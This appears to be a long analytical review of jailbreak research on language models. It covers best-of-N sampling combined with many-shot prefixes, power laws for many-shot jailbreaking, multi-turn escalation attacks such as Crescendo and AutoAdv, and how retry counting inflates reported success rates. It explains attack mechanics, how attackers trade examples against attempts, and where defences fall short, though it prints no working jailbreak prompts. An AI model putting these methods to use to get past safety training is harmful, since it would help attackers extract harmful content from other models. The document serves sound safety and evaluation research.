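sample efficiency gain at s = N_plain(s) / N_combined(s)

Hughes and colleagues measured how many attempts the attack with the prefix needed to match the success rate that the plain attack reached after 6,000 attempts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet with text inputs, that rate was 74.2%, and the attack with the prefix reached it in 218 attempts, a reduction by a factor of about 28.

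This choice makes gains hard to compare between models. GPT-4o's gain of 40 was measured at a success rate of 86%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's gain of 17 was measured at 45%. Very large gains are also imprecise. If Gemini 1.5 Flash had needed four attempts with images instead of three, its gain would have been 1,500 instead of 2,000.

The published figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are inconsistent. In the introduction, Hughes and colleagues report a 28-fold gain, from 6,000 attempts to 274, but that reduction is only about 22-fold. The appendix gives 218 attempts instead of 274, which matches the 28-fold figure. The number 274 appears in none of the appendix tables, so it may be left over from an earlier analysis.

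The discrepancy between a gain of 22 and a gain of 28 corresponds to only about 1.4 percentage points in success rate, or two requests out of 159. The combined attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 74.2% after 218 attempts and 89.2% after 6,000, and a power law drawn through those two points gives about 75.6% after 274. Success curves are so flat at this stage that a slight change in the success rate means a large change in the number of attempts, so any gain of this kind is best read as a rough estimate.

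Other figures differ because they measure different things.

| Gain | Where it appears | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Introduction and figure caption | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text |
| 34 | Main text | Average of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (28) and GPT-4o (40), text |
| 18 | Main text | Average of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (17) and GPT-4o (18), images |
| 68 | Figure caption | Described as the largest gain for images, but matches no result in the appendix |
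| 222 | Main text | Average of Gemini 1.5 Pro (194) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (250), speech |
| 250 | Figure caption | Gemini 1.5 Flash, speech |

The caption gives 28 as the largest gain for text, although the appendix lists 40 for GPT-4o and 85 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The figure for how much the many-shot prefix saved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 28. The right figure for the typical saving with text on the two strongest non-Google models is 34, and the figure of 68 is unreliable.

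The main text gives the increases in success rate in relative terms, which causes a similar problem. For text, composition raised the success rate by 12% on GPT-4o, 20% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, or 11, 15 and 12 percentage points. For speech, the main text reports a 34% increase on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the appendix implies 48% (28 points) for that model and 34% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the two models were probably mixed up.

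Hughes and colleagues put the increase at up to 35% in their original abstract and kept this figure in the abstract of the NeurIPS version. The closest result is the rise of 35.8 percentage points for text on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The rises were larger with images, at 39 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55 on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Hughes and colleagues repeated both the 35% figure and the 28-fold gain in their LessWrong announcement.

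### Why the combination beats both of its parts

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt with the many-shot prefix broke 6% of requests and 250 plain attempts broke 50%. Used separately, the two methods would have broken at most 56%, the total if they broke none of the same requests. The combined attack broke 74% with fewer attempts.

A prefix can greatly increase a request's chance of success and still leave that chance low. Suppose it raises the success probability from 1 in 5,600 to 1 in 200. A single attempt will still almost certainly fail, so testing the prefix without repeated sampling will show no effect on this request. Over 218 attempts, though, the prefix raises the chance of at least one success from about 4% to about 66%.

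The same reasoning gives the gain a simple interpretation. If the prefix multiplies a request's success probability p by k, and the result is still small, the chance that N attempts all fail is

(1 − kp)^N ≈ e^(−kpN) ≈ (1 − p)^(kN)

So N attempts with the prefix are as likely to produce a success as kN attempts without it. If k were the same for every request, the sample efficiency gain would equal k at every success rate, and a gain of 28 would mean that the prefix had made each attempt 28 times as likely to succeed. In practice, a prefix will help some requests more than others, so the gain depends on the target success rate and the success curve changes form.

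The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. The search for a prefix violates this assumption because each new prefix depends on earlier failures, so Biroli excludes such searches from his model. Once the search ends, attempts that use the chosen prefix are independent.

Hughes and colleagues measured the many-shot prefix with a single attempt and with thousands of altered attempts, but not with thousands of unaltered ones. We therefore can't tell from their results how much of the improvement came from the alterations and how much came from sampling more responses.

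Instead of adding a prefix, Zhang and colleagues used a fixed template to rewrite each request as a code-completion task, and sent the same prompt 100 times. They targeted Llama 3.1 8B with a defence called SAGE, which instructs the model to assess a request before answering it. A single attempt with the code version succeeded 4.7% of the time, while 100 attempts succeeded on 67% of the requests. The prompt never changed, so the increase came from random sampling of the responses. With ordinary random alterations, 100 attempts succeeded on 3% of the requests.

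The 67% figure came from a template that contained a programming mistake, and two repeats with a corrected version gave 61% and 59%. When Zhang and colleagues counted only responses with operationally useful details, the number of broken requests fell from 67 to 24 out of 100. Hughes and colleagues counted incomplete answers as successes and did not grade severity, so the reduction in attempts needed to get a useful answer could be quite different from 28-fold.

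### Counting the cost of the search

The sample efficiency gain covers only the attempts made after the attacker has a prefix. A single run of the search can use up to 120 responses from the target model, and Hughes and colleagues made many runs, adjusting the attacking model's instructions and starting new runs from earlier successes. They do not report the total. The many-shot prefix also required earlier attempts, since its 100 examples came from best-of-N attacks.

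The search adds fewer attempts per request when more requests share the prefix. On GPT-4o, the combined attack needed 149 attempts and the plain attack needed 6,000, a 40-fold reduction. If the search had used 10,000 responses, spreading them over 159 requests would add 63 attempts to each and lower the reduction to 28-fold. An attacker with only one request would need 10,149 attempts in total, more than with the plain attack. An attacker who copies a published prefix doesn't need to search. Long prefixes also make each attempt more expensive, because providers charge for the text they process.

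In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) measured the total computation, including the search for a prompt, used by five existing attacks that each optimize a prompt for one request at a time. These attacks normally use almost all their computation on the search and then take a single response. In GCG, which searches for text to add after the request, generating that response takes less than 0.01% of the computation.

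The researchers saved the intermediate prompts from each search and sampled many responses to each one, so they could work out how the attacks would have performed with a different split of effort between searching and sampling. They used 100 HarmBench requests and four open models, including one with circuit breaking. Shifting effort from searching to sampling raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same total computation, and cut the computation needed to reach the same success rate by up to a factor of 100. These are the best cases among many combinations of attack and model.

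Beyer and colleagues also found that many common search strategies did little to make responses more harmful as the search went on. An optimized prompt can still raise the chance of success, but a long search may add less than putting the same effort into sampling. Including repeated sampling in a test could also change how models rank against each other.

### How far the results carry over

Hughes and colleagues chose an effective prefix for each model, so an attacker whose search went less well could expect a smaller gain than they report. On written requests to Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best prefix alone succeeded on seven times as many requests as the average prefix. The researchers also do not say whether they kept the requests used in the search separate from the 159 used in the test, and any overlap would have favoured the prefixes they found. This concern applies least to the text result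 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the many-shot examples came from a separate collection.

All nine results come from the same 159 requests and from 2024 models. A newer model may resist a particular prefix completely, which would eliminate the gain, or resist plain attempts so well that nobody can measure how many the plain attack would need. The gain of 28 was measured with one prefix on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and there is no good reason to apply it to current Claude models.

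More recent experiments on open models support the general idea. Zhang and colleagues also attacked Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than Llama 3.1 8B but protected by the same defence, SAGE. The code version succeeded on 3.2% of single attempts. With 100 attempts per request, it broke 22% of requests, compared with 2% for random alterations. On three smaller models without a defence, the code version succeeded on about half of all attempts. Among the requests it broke, the median number of attempts before the first success was below two, compared with 11 to 25 for random alterations.

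*AutoDAN-Reasoning* (2025) also adds best-of-N to an optimized attack, but it uses the term as work on improving model outputs usually does, to mean generating several candidates, scoring them and keeping the best. Its N is the number of candidates in a selection step, so it isn't comparable with the number of attempts an attacker makes before the first success.

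## Many-shot context and repeated sampling

An attacker who uses a many-shot context can spend extra effort on more attempts or on more examples in each attempt. Hughes and colleagues varied only the number of attempts, keeping their context for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100 examples. Earlier work had varied the number of examples and found a second power law, which differs from the law for attempts in both its form and the quantity it describes.

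### A power law in the number of examples

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues ran most of their tests on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. They used a model without safety training to write harmful questions and answers, then shuffled them, formatted them as a conversation and added the target request at the end. The target model receives the whole conversation as a single prompt, so it counts as one attempt however many examples it contains.

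The table shows how often Claude 2.0 gave a harmful response to four kinds of request. All the percentages are multiples of 1/256, which suggests 256 requests of each kind with one response each.

| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
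| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

With 8 examples the attack hardly ever worked, and a tester who stopped there would have seen nothing to worry about. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a harmful response written in advance. This probability can rise a thousandfold while the success rate still looks like zero. Its average logarithm followed the law

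E[−log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, P is the probability of the prewritten harmful response, and E is the average over many requests. The left side is 0 when that response is certain and 4.6 when its probability is 1%, so lower values are better for the attacker.

With one example, the left side is C + K, so a larger C means a lower starting probability. The exponent α sets how quickly further examples help, since doubling n multiplies the first term by 2^(−α). (This α is unrelated to the α of the Beta distribution in SABER.) The left side approaches K as n grows. If K is zero, enough examples make the harmful response almost certain, and the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes. If K is positive, the curve flattens and the typical probability never rises above e^(−K).

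The formula fails at n = 0 because its first term is infinite there. Anil and colleagues describe the line's intercept as the probability with no examples, but strictly it corresponds to n = 1, or one example. In an appendix, they fit a variant that is finite at zero by replacing n with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is another fitted constant.

Models other than Claude showed the same pattern. On yes-or-no questions that test for psychopathic traits, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B give the harmful answer nearly every time. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents. Harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions from examples, also followed power laws, so the attack probably relies on the same useful ability to pick up patterns from a prompt.

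### Why safety training only delayed the attack

Anil and colleagues measured the power law during both main stages of safety training: supervised learning, in which the model imitates good responses, and reinforcement learning, in which it gets rewards for them. Both stages lowered the starting probability of a harmful response, but neither lowered the exponent. The researchers then trained the model directly against the attack, using harmless responses to prompts with up to 10 examples, and tested it on prompts with up to 30. This training also lowered the starting probability but left the exponent unchanged.

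A little algebra shows what this buys the defender. Suppose K = 0 and the attack becomes practical once −log P falls to some value L. The attacker then needs

n = (C/L)^(1/α)

examples. If α = 0.5, training that doubles C makes the attacker use four times as many examples. That may be enough if the model's context window, the longest input it accepts, is too short to hold them. But the protection works in reverse too. A second jailbreak that halves C cuts the number of examples to a quarter.

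Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation of why training changes a model's initial odds of harmful behaviour but not how it learns from examples. They treat the model as if it used Bayes' theorem to infer which kind of text it is continuing. In the simplest case, the text is a conversation with either a compliant assistant or one that refuses, and each harmful example multiplies the odds of the compliant one by roughly the same factor. They fitted this law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. The tuning had lowered the initial odds of harmful behaviour but not the model's ability to learn it from examples.

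The Bayesian law and the power law predict different effects from training that lowers the initial odds. Under the Bayesian law, if each example multiplies the odds by 1.1 and training cuts the initial odds by a factor of 1,000, the attacker needs about 73 more examples, whether the attack previously took 50 or 500. Under the power law, training multiplies the number of examples needed, so it protects much better against attacks that were already long.

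It is unclear which law is right. On small models trained on artificial data, Arora and colleagues fitted each law to the first 5% of the curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian law had the lowest error (0.049, against 0.062 for the power law). On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the laws fitted about equally well, and most differences between them were not statistically significant.

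A more recent Bayesian account, *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), adds a term for redundancy, because similar examples provide less new evidence. This fits a result from Claude 2.0, where examples of discrimination alone did not get the model to answer requests about deception, but a mixture of examples from every topic except deception worked about as well as examples of deception.

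### Newer defences and newer models

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) provide the strongest evidence that training can reduce the exponent, in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some many-shot attacks that ended in a proper response. They also tested removing the special markers that show who is speaking, which forces the attacker to invent substitutes. Each measure flattened the line on most of their four test sets, and training often removed the slope entirely. With 48 examples, the original model was highly vulnerable, while the trained model almost never gave an inappropriate response. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original.

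This result may differ from the earlier one because the training contexts were longer. Anil and colleagues trained on contexts of up to 10 examples and tested on contexts three times as long. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful examples, or 65 insulting ones, and tested on up to 48, so no test attack was longer than the longest ones in training. On one set of harmful questions, some slope remained, and from it they project that jailbreaks would reappear at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They mistakenly describe this as four times what the model can accept. Llama 3.1 8B accepts 128,000 tokens, so the projected attack would fit, and the experiment did not test whether the defence would hold against it.

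In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested contexts of up to 128,000 tokens on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models. Attack success did not rise steadily with context length. When the instructions urged the model to ignore its rules, success typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the context grew, and recovered near the maximum length. Filling the 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples made little difference to the overall pattern. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and meaningless filler text often did too.

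These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model simply learns from harmful examples. In the experiments on Claude, adding examples also lengthened the context, so some of the effect could have come from the added length. But the two sets of experiments aren't directly comparable, because most of Kim and colleagues' experiments began with an instruction that was itself a jailbreak. They therefore measured the combined effect of that instruction and the long context, and the context may have changed how well the instruction worked. With an ordinary instruction, the early peak largely disappeared and success rose mainly near the maximum length.

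Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, are more resistant. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied the length of the many-shot context and the amount of reasoning on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. In arithmetic tasks where the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, longer contexts raised the success rate, but enough reasoning brought it close to zero for any given length. On harmful requests, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. Rewording the requests raised that to as much as 25%, and more reasoning did not clearly help. The researchers attributed this to ambiguity over whether some responses broke the rules.

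Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that extra reasoning consistently made models less robust when the attacker could see the intermediate steps.

Many-shot contexts may be much less effective against the newest models. He and Li (2026), in *For Research Purpose Only*, class them among attacks built on fixed templates, many of which they describe as ineffective on the most advanced models. Even on Claude 2.0, Anil and colleagues cut the success rate with 205 examples from 61% to 2% by placing a warning before and after the prompt. Adding 20 examples of refusals instead cut it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues did not measure how the warnings affected harmless requests.

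### Adding other jailbreaks to the examples

Anil and colleagues tested two combinations in detail. The first added a simple black-box jailbreak, wording that puts the model's training to follow instructions in conflict with its training to refuse. They attached it to every example and to the final request. This raised the success rate at every context length for requests about illegal or regulated goods.

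The second composition used a suffix optimized with GCG, a search method that needs access to a model's internals. The researchers again attached the suffix to every example and to the final request. The suffix made a harmful response far more likely when the prompt contained no examples, but made little difference when it contained many.

They attribute this to the suffix's dependence on its position. The search had tuned it for a prompt with no examples, and each added example moved it further from the position where it worked. To test this, they ran a new search with 10 examples already in the prompt and attached the resulting suffix only to the final request. The new suffix worked about equally well with any number of examples from none to about 30.

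That only partly fits the explanation. If suffixes worked only in the position they were tuned for, the new one should have weakened when the researchers changed the number of examples. Perhaps searching with examples present produces a suffix that depends less on its position. Or perhaps the problem with the first suffix was that it was repeated after every example, which the second test avoided. The researchers changed both things at once, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

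A separate group within the team tested a broader combination of jailbreaks on 200 HarmBench requests. With 128 plain examples, the many-shot attack succeeded on 31% of the requests. PAIR, the best of the other attacks that HarmBench's developers had tried on Claude 2.0, succeeded on 2%. Rewriting the example requests in the style of other jailbreaks raised the many-shot success rate to about 40%.

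### Counting examples and attempts together

All of these compositions change the chance that one attempt succeeds. An attacker can then repeat the attempt. If an attempt with n examples succeeds with probability P(n), and attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/P(n) attempts on average. If P(n) follows the many-shot law exactly, then

average attempts = 1/P(n) = e^(C·n^(−α) + K)

With 16 examples and a hypothetical request for which C = 20, α = 0.5 and K = 0, C·n^(−α) is 20/4 = 5, so P is e^(−5), or about 0.7%.

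| Examples | Success per attempt | Average attempts to first success | Success within 10 attempts | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.7% | 148 | 7% | 49% |
| 64 | 8.2% | 12 | 58% | over 99.9% |
| 256 | 29% | 3.5 | 97% | over 99.9% |

The first fourfold increase in examples cuts the number of attempts by a factor of 12, and the second cuts it by a factor of 3.5, so the gain from adding examples depends on how many the attacker already has.

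The chance that the request survives N attempts with n examples each is

(1 − e^(−(C·n^(−α) + K)))^N

The success rate depends on both the number of examples in the prompt and the number of attempts (N), so a law in only one of these variables holds only for a fixed value of the other. A tester who made single attempts with 16 examples would record a success rate under 1% and might conclude that the model was safe, although at least one of 100 such attempts would succeed about half the time. A tester who measured only how success grows with N at 16 examples could not predict the result at 64. The drop from 6,000 attempts to 274 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is likewise specific to 100 examples.

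There is no fixed rate of exchange between the two kinds of effort either. Setting N equal to 1/P(n) and solving for n gives

n = (C/(log N − K))^(1/α)

For the invented request, an attacker needs about 75 examples with 10 attempts, 19 with 100 attempts, and 8 with 1,000. The first tenfold increase in attempts saves 56 examples, but the second saves only 11. Longer contexts also make each attempt more expensive, so the attack with the fewest attempts may not be the cheapest.

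Repetition matters most when K is above zero. If K = 3, the success probability never exceeds 5% however many examples the attacker adds, but 20 attempts are still enough on average. If a filter blocks every long prompt, P is zero, and more attempts won't help unless the attacker first shortens or disguises the context.

### From log-probabilities to real success rates

The invented case treats P as the chance of getting any harmful response to one request. The published law describes the average logarithm of the probability of particular responses, which is not the logarithm of the average success rate. Suppose one request succeeds 10% of the time and another succeeds 0.001% of the time. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities and converting back gives 0.1%, which suggests 1,000 attempts. But if an attacker picks one of the two requests at random, a single attempt succeeds about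 5% of the time.

Measuring the probability of a particular prewritten response can also understate the risk, because a model can express the same harmful content in many ways. The probability of one paragraph may be minute even when some harmful response is likely. This problem is much smaller for yes-or-no questions, where the prewritten response is practically the only harmful one. The measure can also overstate an attack's success. On Llama 3.1 8B, Kim and colleagues found that the log-probability of harmful responses improved steadily as they added examples, while the success rate stayed near zero over most of the range. They point out that models predict almost any text better in a longer context, so part of the improvement may be unrelated to jailbreaking. For open-ended requests, a tester who wants to estimate numbers of attempts has to sample responses and judge them.

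Requests also differ in difficulty at any given number of examples, so a forecast based on the average success probability would overstate the success rate of repeated attempts, as it does for plain sampling. A joint law therefore requires calculating the failure rate for each request separately and then averaging those rates.

With enough attempts, the average failure rate depends on very few requests. Biroli calculated failure rates for random subsets of his test requests and found that each subset followed the general law only until its hardest request dominated the average. After that, the subset's failure rate fell exponentially. Larger subsets followed the law for longer, so a small test set can make a model look easier to break with repeated attempts than it is.

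Differences in difficulty between requests can also change as the context grows. With 64 examples, Claude 2.0 was about equally vulnerable to requests for discriminatory content (33.2%) and requests about illegal or regulated goods (31.3%). With 128 examples, the rates were 64.5% and 39.8%. Forecasts based on the spread of difficulty at one context length may therefore be poor at another, even for the same model and requests.

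## Multi-turn escalation and retries

In multi-turn escalation, the attacker holds a real conversation with the target model, whereas a many-shot prompt contains a conversation that the attacker wrote in advance. The attacker opens with questions that the model has no reason to refuse, then builds each message on the last answer until the harmful request looks like a small next step. By that point the model may have accepted the attacker's framing or supplied part of the material. In Crescendo, a well-known automated version, an attacking model reads each reply before it writes the next message.

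Multi-turn attacks often have much higher success rates than single prompts, but a conversation also gives the attacker several tries, which alone would raise the rate.

### Where conversations hide attempts

Researchers usually report success per conversation, and one conversation can contain many attempts. An attack that asks for something harmful in every message and stops at the first success has as many attempts as messages. After a refusal, the attacking model may delete the exchange and send a reworded message, which makes the final transcript shorter than the attack was. It may also abandon a conversation and start another with a different plan, or run several conversations in parallel.

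*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists the retry allowances for five published attacks. In settings based on the original papers, Crescendo can retry a refused message up to ten times. ActorBreaker can try five different plans for one request, and X-Teaming, which divides the work among several models, can try ten. Some attacks also query the target for other reasons. Chain of Attack, for example, gets a response without the conversation history to measure how much the history helps.

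Even ASR@N can understate the number of attempts if N counts conversations. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested scripted conversations of two to six messages and counted each conversation as one trial. According to one automated judge, success against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 68% in one trial to 94% in ten trials, or 20 to 60 messages.

Counting every message as an attempt puts escalation at a disadvantage, because a harmless opening question can't produce a harmful answer. But that question still uses up a message and gives the provider something to notice. In practice, an attacker with five messages has to choose between holding one conversation and making five separate requests.

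### AutoAdv: 86% against 35%

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) used Grok-3-mini to rewrite requests from AdvBench and send them to Llama 3.1 8B. If the judge marked an attempt as a failure, Grok-3-mini read the response and wrote another message in the same conversation. The attack succeeded on 35% of requests with one message and 86% with up to five. Reddy and colleagues attribute the increase to the attacker's adaptation and suggest that long exchanges weaken the target's defences.

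Repetition alone could produce almost the same result. If every request had a 35% chance per attempt, the success rate after five independent attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.35)^5 = 88%

That figure is an upper limit, because it falls when some requests are harder than others. If half the requests succeeded 60% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average would still be 35%, but five attempts would succeed on only 70% of the requests. If 35% of the requests always succeeded and the rest never did, extra attempts would add nothing.

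The SABER experiments allow a more realistic guess. For Jailbreak-R1, which also has a model rewrite requests, the fitted α on the same target was 0.64 or 0.51, depending on the judge. A Beta distribution with a mean of 35% and either value of α gives an ASR@5 of 65 to 68%. Plain retries would then explain about 30 points of AutoAdv's 51-point gain, leaving about 20 unexplained. This estimate is rough because the spread of difficulty comes from a different attack on different requests.

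The remaining 20 points could come from the conversation history or from what the attacking model learns. Grok-3-mini receives each refusal, and AutoAdv also records which approaches have worked on other requests. A good control would have the same attacking model, with the same record, rewrite each request five times and send each version in a new conversation. If the model wrote all five versions without receiving any replies, the result would measure the effect of repetition alone. If it received each refusal before writing the next version, the improvement would measure the effect of feedback. Any further improvement from keeping all five messages in one conversation would come from the history's effect on the target.

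### How much of the success is search

Zhang, Wei and colleagues rebuilt their five attacks from interchangeable parts: a general strategy, a prompt writer, a method for revising failed prompts, a judge, and a control policy that decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop. All five attacks used Qwen2.5 32B as the attacking model and the same 159 HarmBench requests, with conversations of up to five turns. The looser setting allowed 50 interactions with the target per request, while the stricter one allowed 10 interactions, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. An interaction is one message and one response, so it is almost the same as an attempt.

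The table shows success rates on two OpenAI models. In the columns marked "strict", an attack counted as successful only if three judges agreed that it had succeeded.

| Attack | GPT-4o, 50 | GPT-4o, 10 | GPT-4o, 10, strict | GPT-5, 50 | GPT-5, 10 | GPT-5, 10, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74% | 79% | 67% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| Chain of Attack | 93% | 81% | 45% | 81% | 46% | 11% |
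| ActorBreaker | 65% | 31% | 20% | 35% | 15% | 11% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 87% | 79% | 18% | 71% | 65% | 8% |
| X-Teaming | 88% | 72% | 60% | 57% | 32% | 25% |

Attacks that rely on restarting or backtracking lost the most under the tight budget. ActorBreaker's success rate fell by more than half on both models, and X-Teaming's fell by 16 points on GPT-4o and 25 on GPT-5. Crescendo's barely changed, which suggests that retrying a refused message adds little after the first few retries. Its rate on GPT-4o was higher with fewer interactions, but the difference is only eight requests and may be chance. Foot-in-the-Door, which escalates through a planned series of small steps, also looks stable, but the stricter judging removes most of its successes.

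Restarting the whole conversation worked better. In a separate test, Zhang, Wei and colleagues ran Crescendo's prompt writer up to 15 times per request, with the same strategy each time and only random changes in wording. Its success rate rose quickly over the first few runs. X-Teaming's prompt writer, which had a new plan for every run, improved more slowly and ended with about the same success rate. Repeated sampling therefore works on whole conversations much as it does on single prompts.

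Success also depends on factors other than the size of the search. With GPT-4o as the target and a cap of 20 interactions, changing the prompt writer affected success more than changing the revision method or the control policy. The writers from Crescendo and X-Teaming generate each message using the replies so far, while the other three plan the sequence in advance. That may be why these two attacks did best under strict judging, although the writers differ in other ways too.

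The control policy also mattered at a fixed budget. Zhang, Wei and colleagues combined Crescendo's prompt writer with X-Teaming's revision method and control policy, which beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 models. Plain Crescendo did better on the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On GPT-5, the combined attack reached 39%, compared with 25% for Crescendo and 33% for X-Teaming. None of these experiments included a single-turn attack, so they can't show whether the same messages would have achieved more as separate requests.

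### Taking the conversation away

If a multi-turn attack succeeds because of the conversation history, removing that history should make it fail. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 537 conversations in which people had jailbroken a model. Its method, M2S, merges the user's messages into one prompt, using one of three fixed layouts, and leaves out the model's replies.

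The results were mixed for any one layout. Compared with replaying the original conversation, success changed by between −7.8 and +14.3 percentage points, depending on the layout and the model. When Ha and colleagues took the best of the three layouts for each conversation, success rose on all four models, by 3.6 to 17.5 points. On GPT-4o, the original conversations succeeded 72% of the time, single layouts 68 to 86%, and the best of three 89%. (The paper also mentions a rise from 70% to 85%, but as a hypothetical example.)

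Taking the best of three means making three attempts, but any conversation with three or more messages uses at least as many. By this count, the single prompts did as well or better. But they sometimes produced less harmful responses. On GPT-4o mini, 32% of the original conversations received the highest harmfulness score, compared with 16 to 23% for single layouts.

M2S also started from conversations that had already worked, in which people wrote their messages in response to a model's answers. The experiment shows that an attack often works without the target's earlier replies in the prompt, but the attacker may still have needed to read those replies to write the messages.

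Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, found a similar pattern without rewriting any messages. They took successful conversations from X-Teaming and from TROJail, an attacking model trained through reinforcement learning. In new conversations, they sent only the attacker's last message, then the last two, and so on, and the target wrote fresh replies. For each original conversation, they recorded the shortest sequence that worked about as well.

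For 111 five-message conversations from X-Teaming, the shortest sequence that still succeeded averaged 51% of the original length, or about two and a half messages. Among two-message conversations, the published averages imply that the last message alone was enough in 54% of cases for X-Teaming and 64% for TROJail. These figures probably understate how much history the attacks need, because each length tested is a new random sample and a short sequence can sometimes succeed by luck. Many of the longer conversations still needed part of their history.

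Too much conversation history can hinder an attack. Wei and colleagues gave failed five-turn attacks another five turns. With X-Teaming, continuing the failed conversation raised success by an average of 8.8 percentage points across six models. Returning to the most promising point and keeping only the messages needed to reproduce it raised success by 17.4 points. On the recent GPT-5.6 Luna, success rose from 14% to 22% with the full history and to 34% with the shortened one. But finding the shortened history can take up to ten extra messages, which don't appear to be counted in the five additional turns. Some of the advantage may therefore again come from uncounted retries.

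*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) removed one earlier exchange at a time, kept the attacker's final message and sampled a new response to it. In conversations where the attack had succeeded, 47.1% of these removals made it fail.

The 47.1% is evidence that history matters, but it needs to be compared with how often a new response fails when the target still sees the complete conversation. A new response can fail even then. Hughes and colleagues, for example, found that successful text prompts worked again only about 30% of the time. The 52.9% is also uncertain, because removing one exchange may make no difference if another serves the same purpose.

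### Evidence that conversation adds something

The same study has the best evidence that multi-turn attacks can outperform single-prompt ones. It compared the two on three open models. On HarmBench requests to Qwen2.5 7B, multi-turn attacks had no clear advantage. The single-prompt attack AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 71% of requests, while the multi-turn attacks Crescendo and X-Teaming succeeded on 64% and 47%. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, all three single-prompt attacks succeeded on fewer than 4% of requests, while X-Teaming succeeded on 36% and ActorAttack (another name for ActorBreaker) on 41%.

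Repeating AutoDAN-Turbo would not easily close that gap. Its success rate on gpt-oss-20b was 3.8%, so five independent runs could reach at most 17%, and reaching 41% would take at least 14. But the attacks also differ in how they write their prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the history.

He, Wen and colleagues also trained their own multi-turn attacker, TRACE, giving more credit to the messages that contributed to success. It succeeded on more than 80% of requests to gpt-oss-20b within four turns. It also did better than attacks that made as many calls to the target, or many more, so its advantage doesn't come from a larger budget. A single-prompt attacker trained the same way against the same target might share some of that advantage.

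*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) suggests how conversation history could help an attacker. By the end of a Crescendo conversation, the target's internal representation of the harmful response was closer to its representations of harmless text than to those of harmful text. The effect was weaker when the target was given only the harmful request. Crescendo also got past circuit breaking, but plain best-of-N sampling did too on about half the requests.

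Song and colleagues report that the advantage of conversations over single prompts grows with the number of turns. In the categories where single prompts did worst, six-message conversations raised success by up to 44.8 percentage points. The comparison favours conversations because it sets six messages against one, and because the researchers had built their collection by keeping conversations that worked on several models. The single prompts, which came from ADV-LLM and covered the same requests, were not selected this way.

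A smaller test on 50 new requests avoids most of that selection and shows smaller differences. On Llama 3.1 8B, single prompts succeeded on 8% of requests, and new conversations of two to six messages succeeded on 21%. Three independent single-prompt attempts at the 8% rate could succeed on up to 22%. Longer conversations of seven to ten messages succeeded on 15%. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the rate was 14% for single prompts, 17% for the shorter conversations and 18% for the longer ones.

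*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) reports that later turns always revealed some failures that the first turn had missed, although whether adaptive conversations had a higher success rate than adaptive single prompts depended on the task and the target model. A tester who wants to find as many kinds of failure as possible therefore has a reason to include conversations even if the average success rate doesn't improve.

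### Counting every message

In some multi-turn attacks, most successes come on the first message. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose among 40 persuasion techniques and hold conversations of up to five turns. Across four target models, the first message succeeded on 63 to 71% of 543 requests, and the average successful attack took between 1.20 and 1.37 messages. Training encouraged early success by dividing the reward for success by the turn number. A trained attacker can therefore often succeed without a long conversation, but these results are little evidence of how quickly other multi-turn attacks succeed.

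The calculation for AutoAdv can be applied to any attack with results by turn, and it gives the highest success rate that independent repetition alone could produce. A success rate above this ceiling means that something else is helping, but a lower rate is inconclusive because repetition alone may fall well short of the ceiling.

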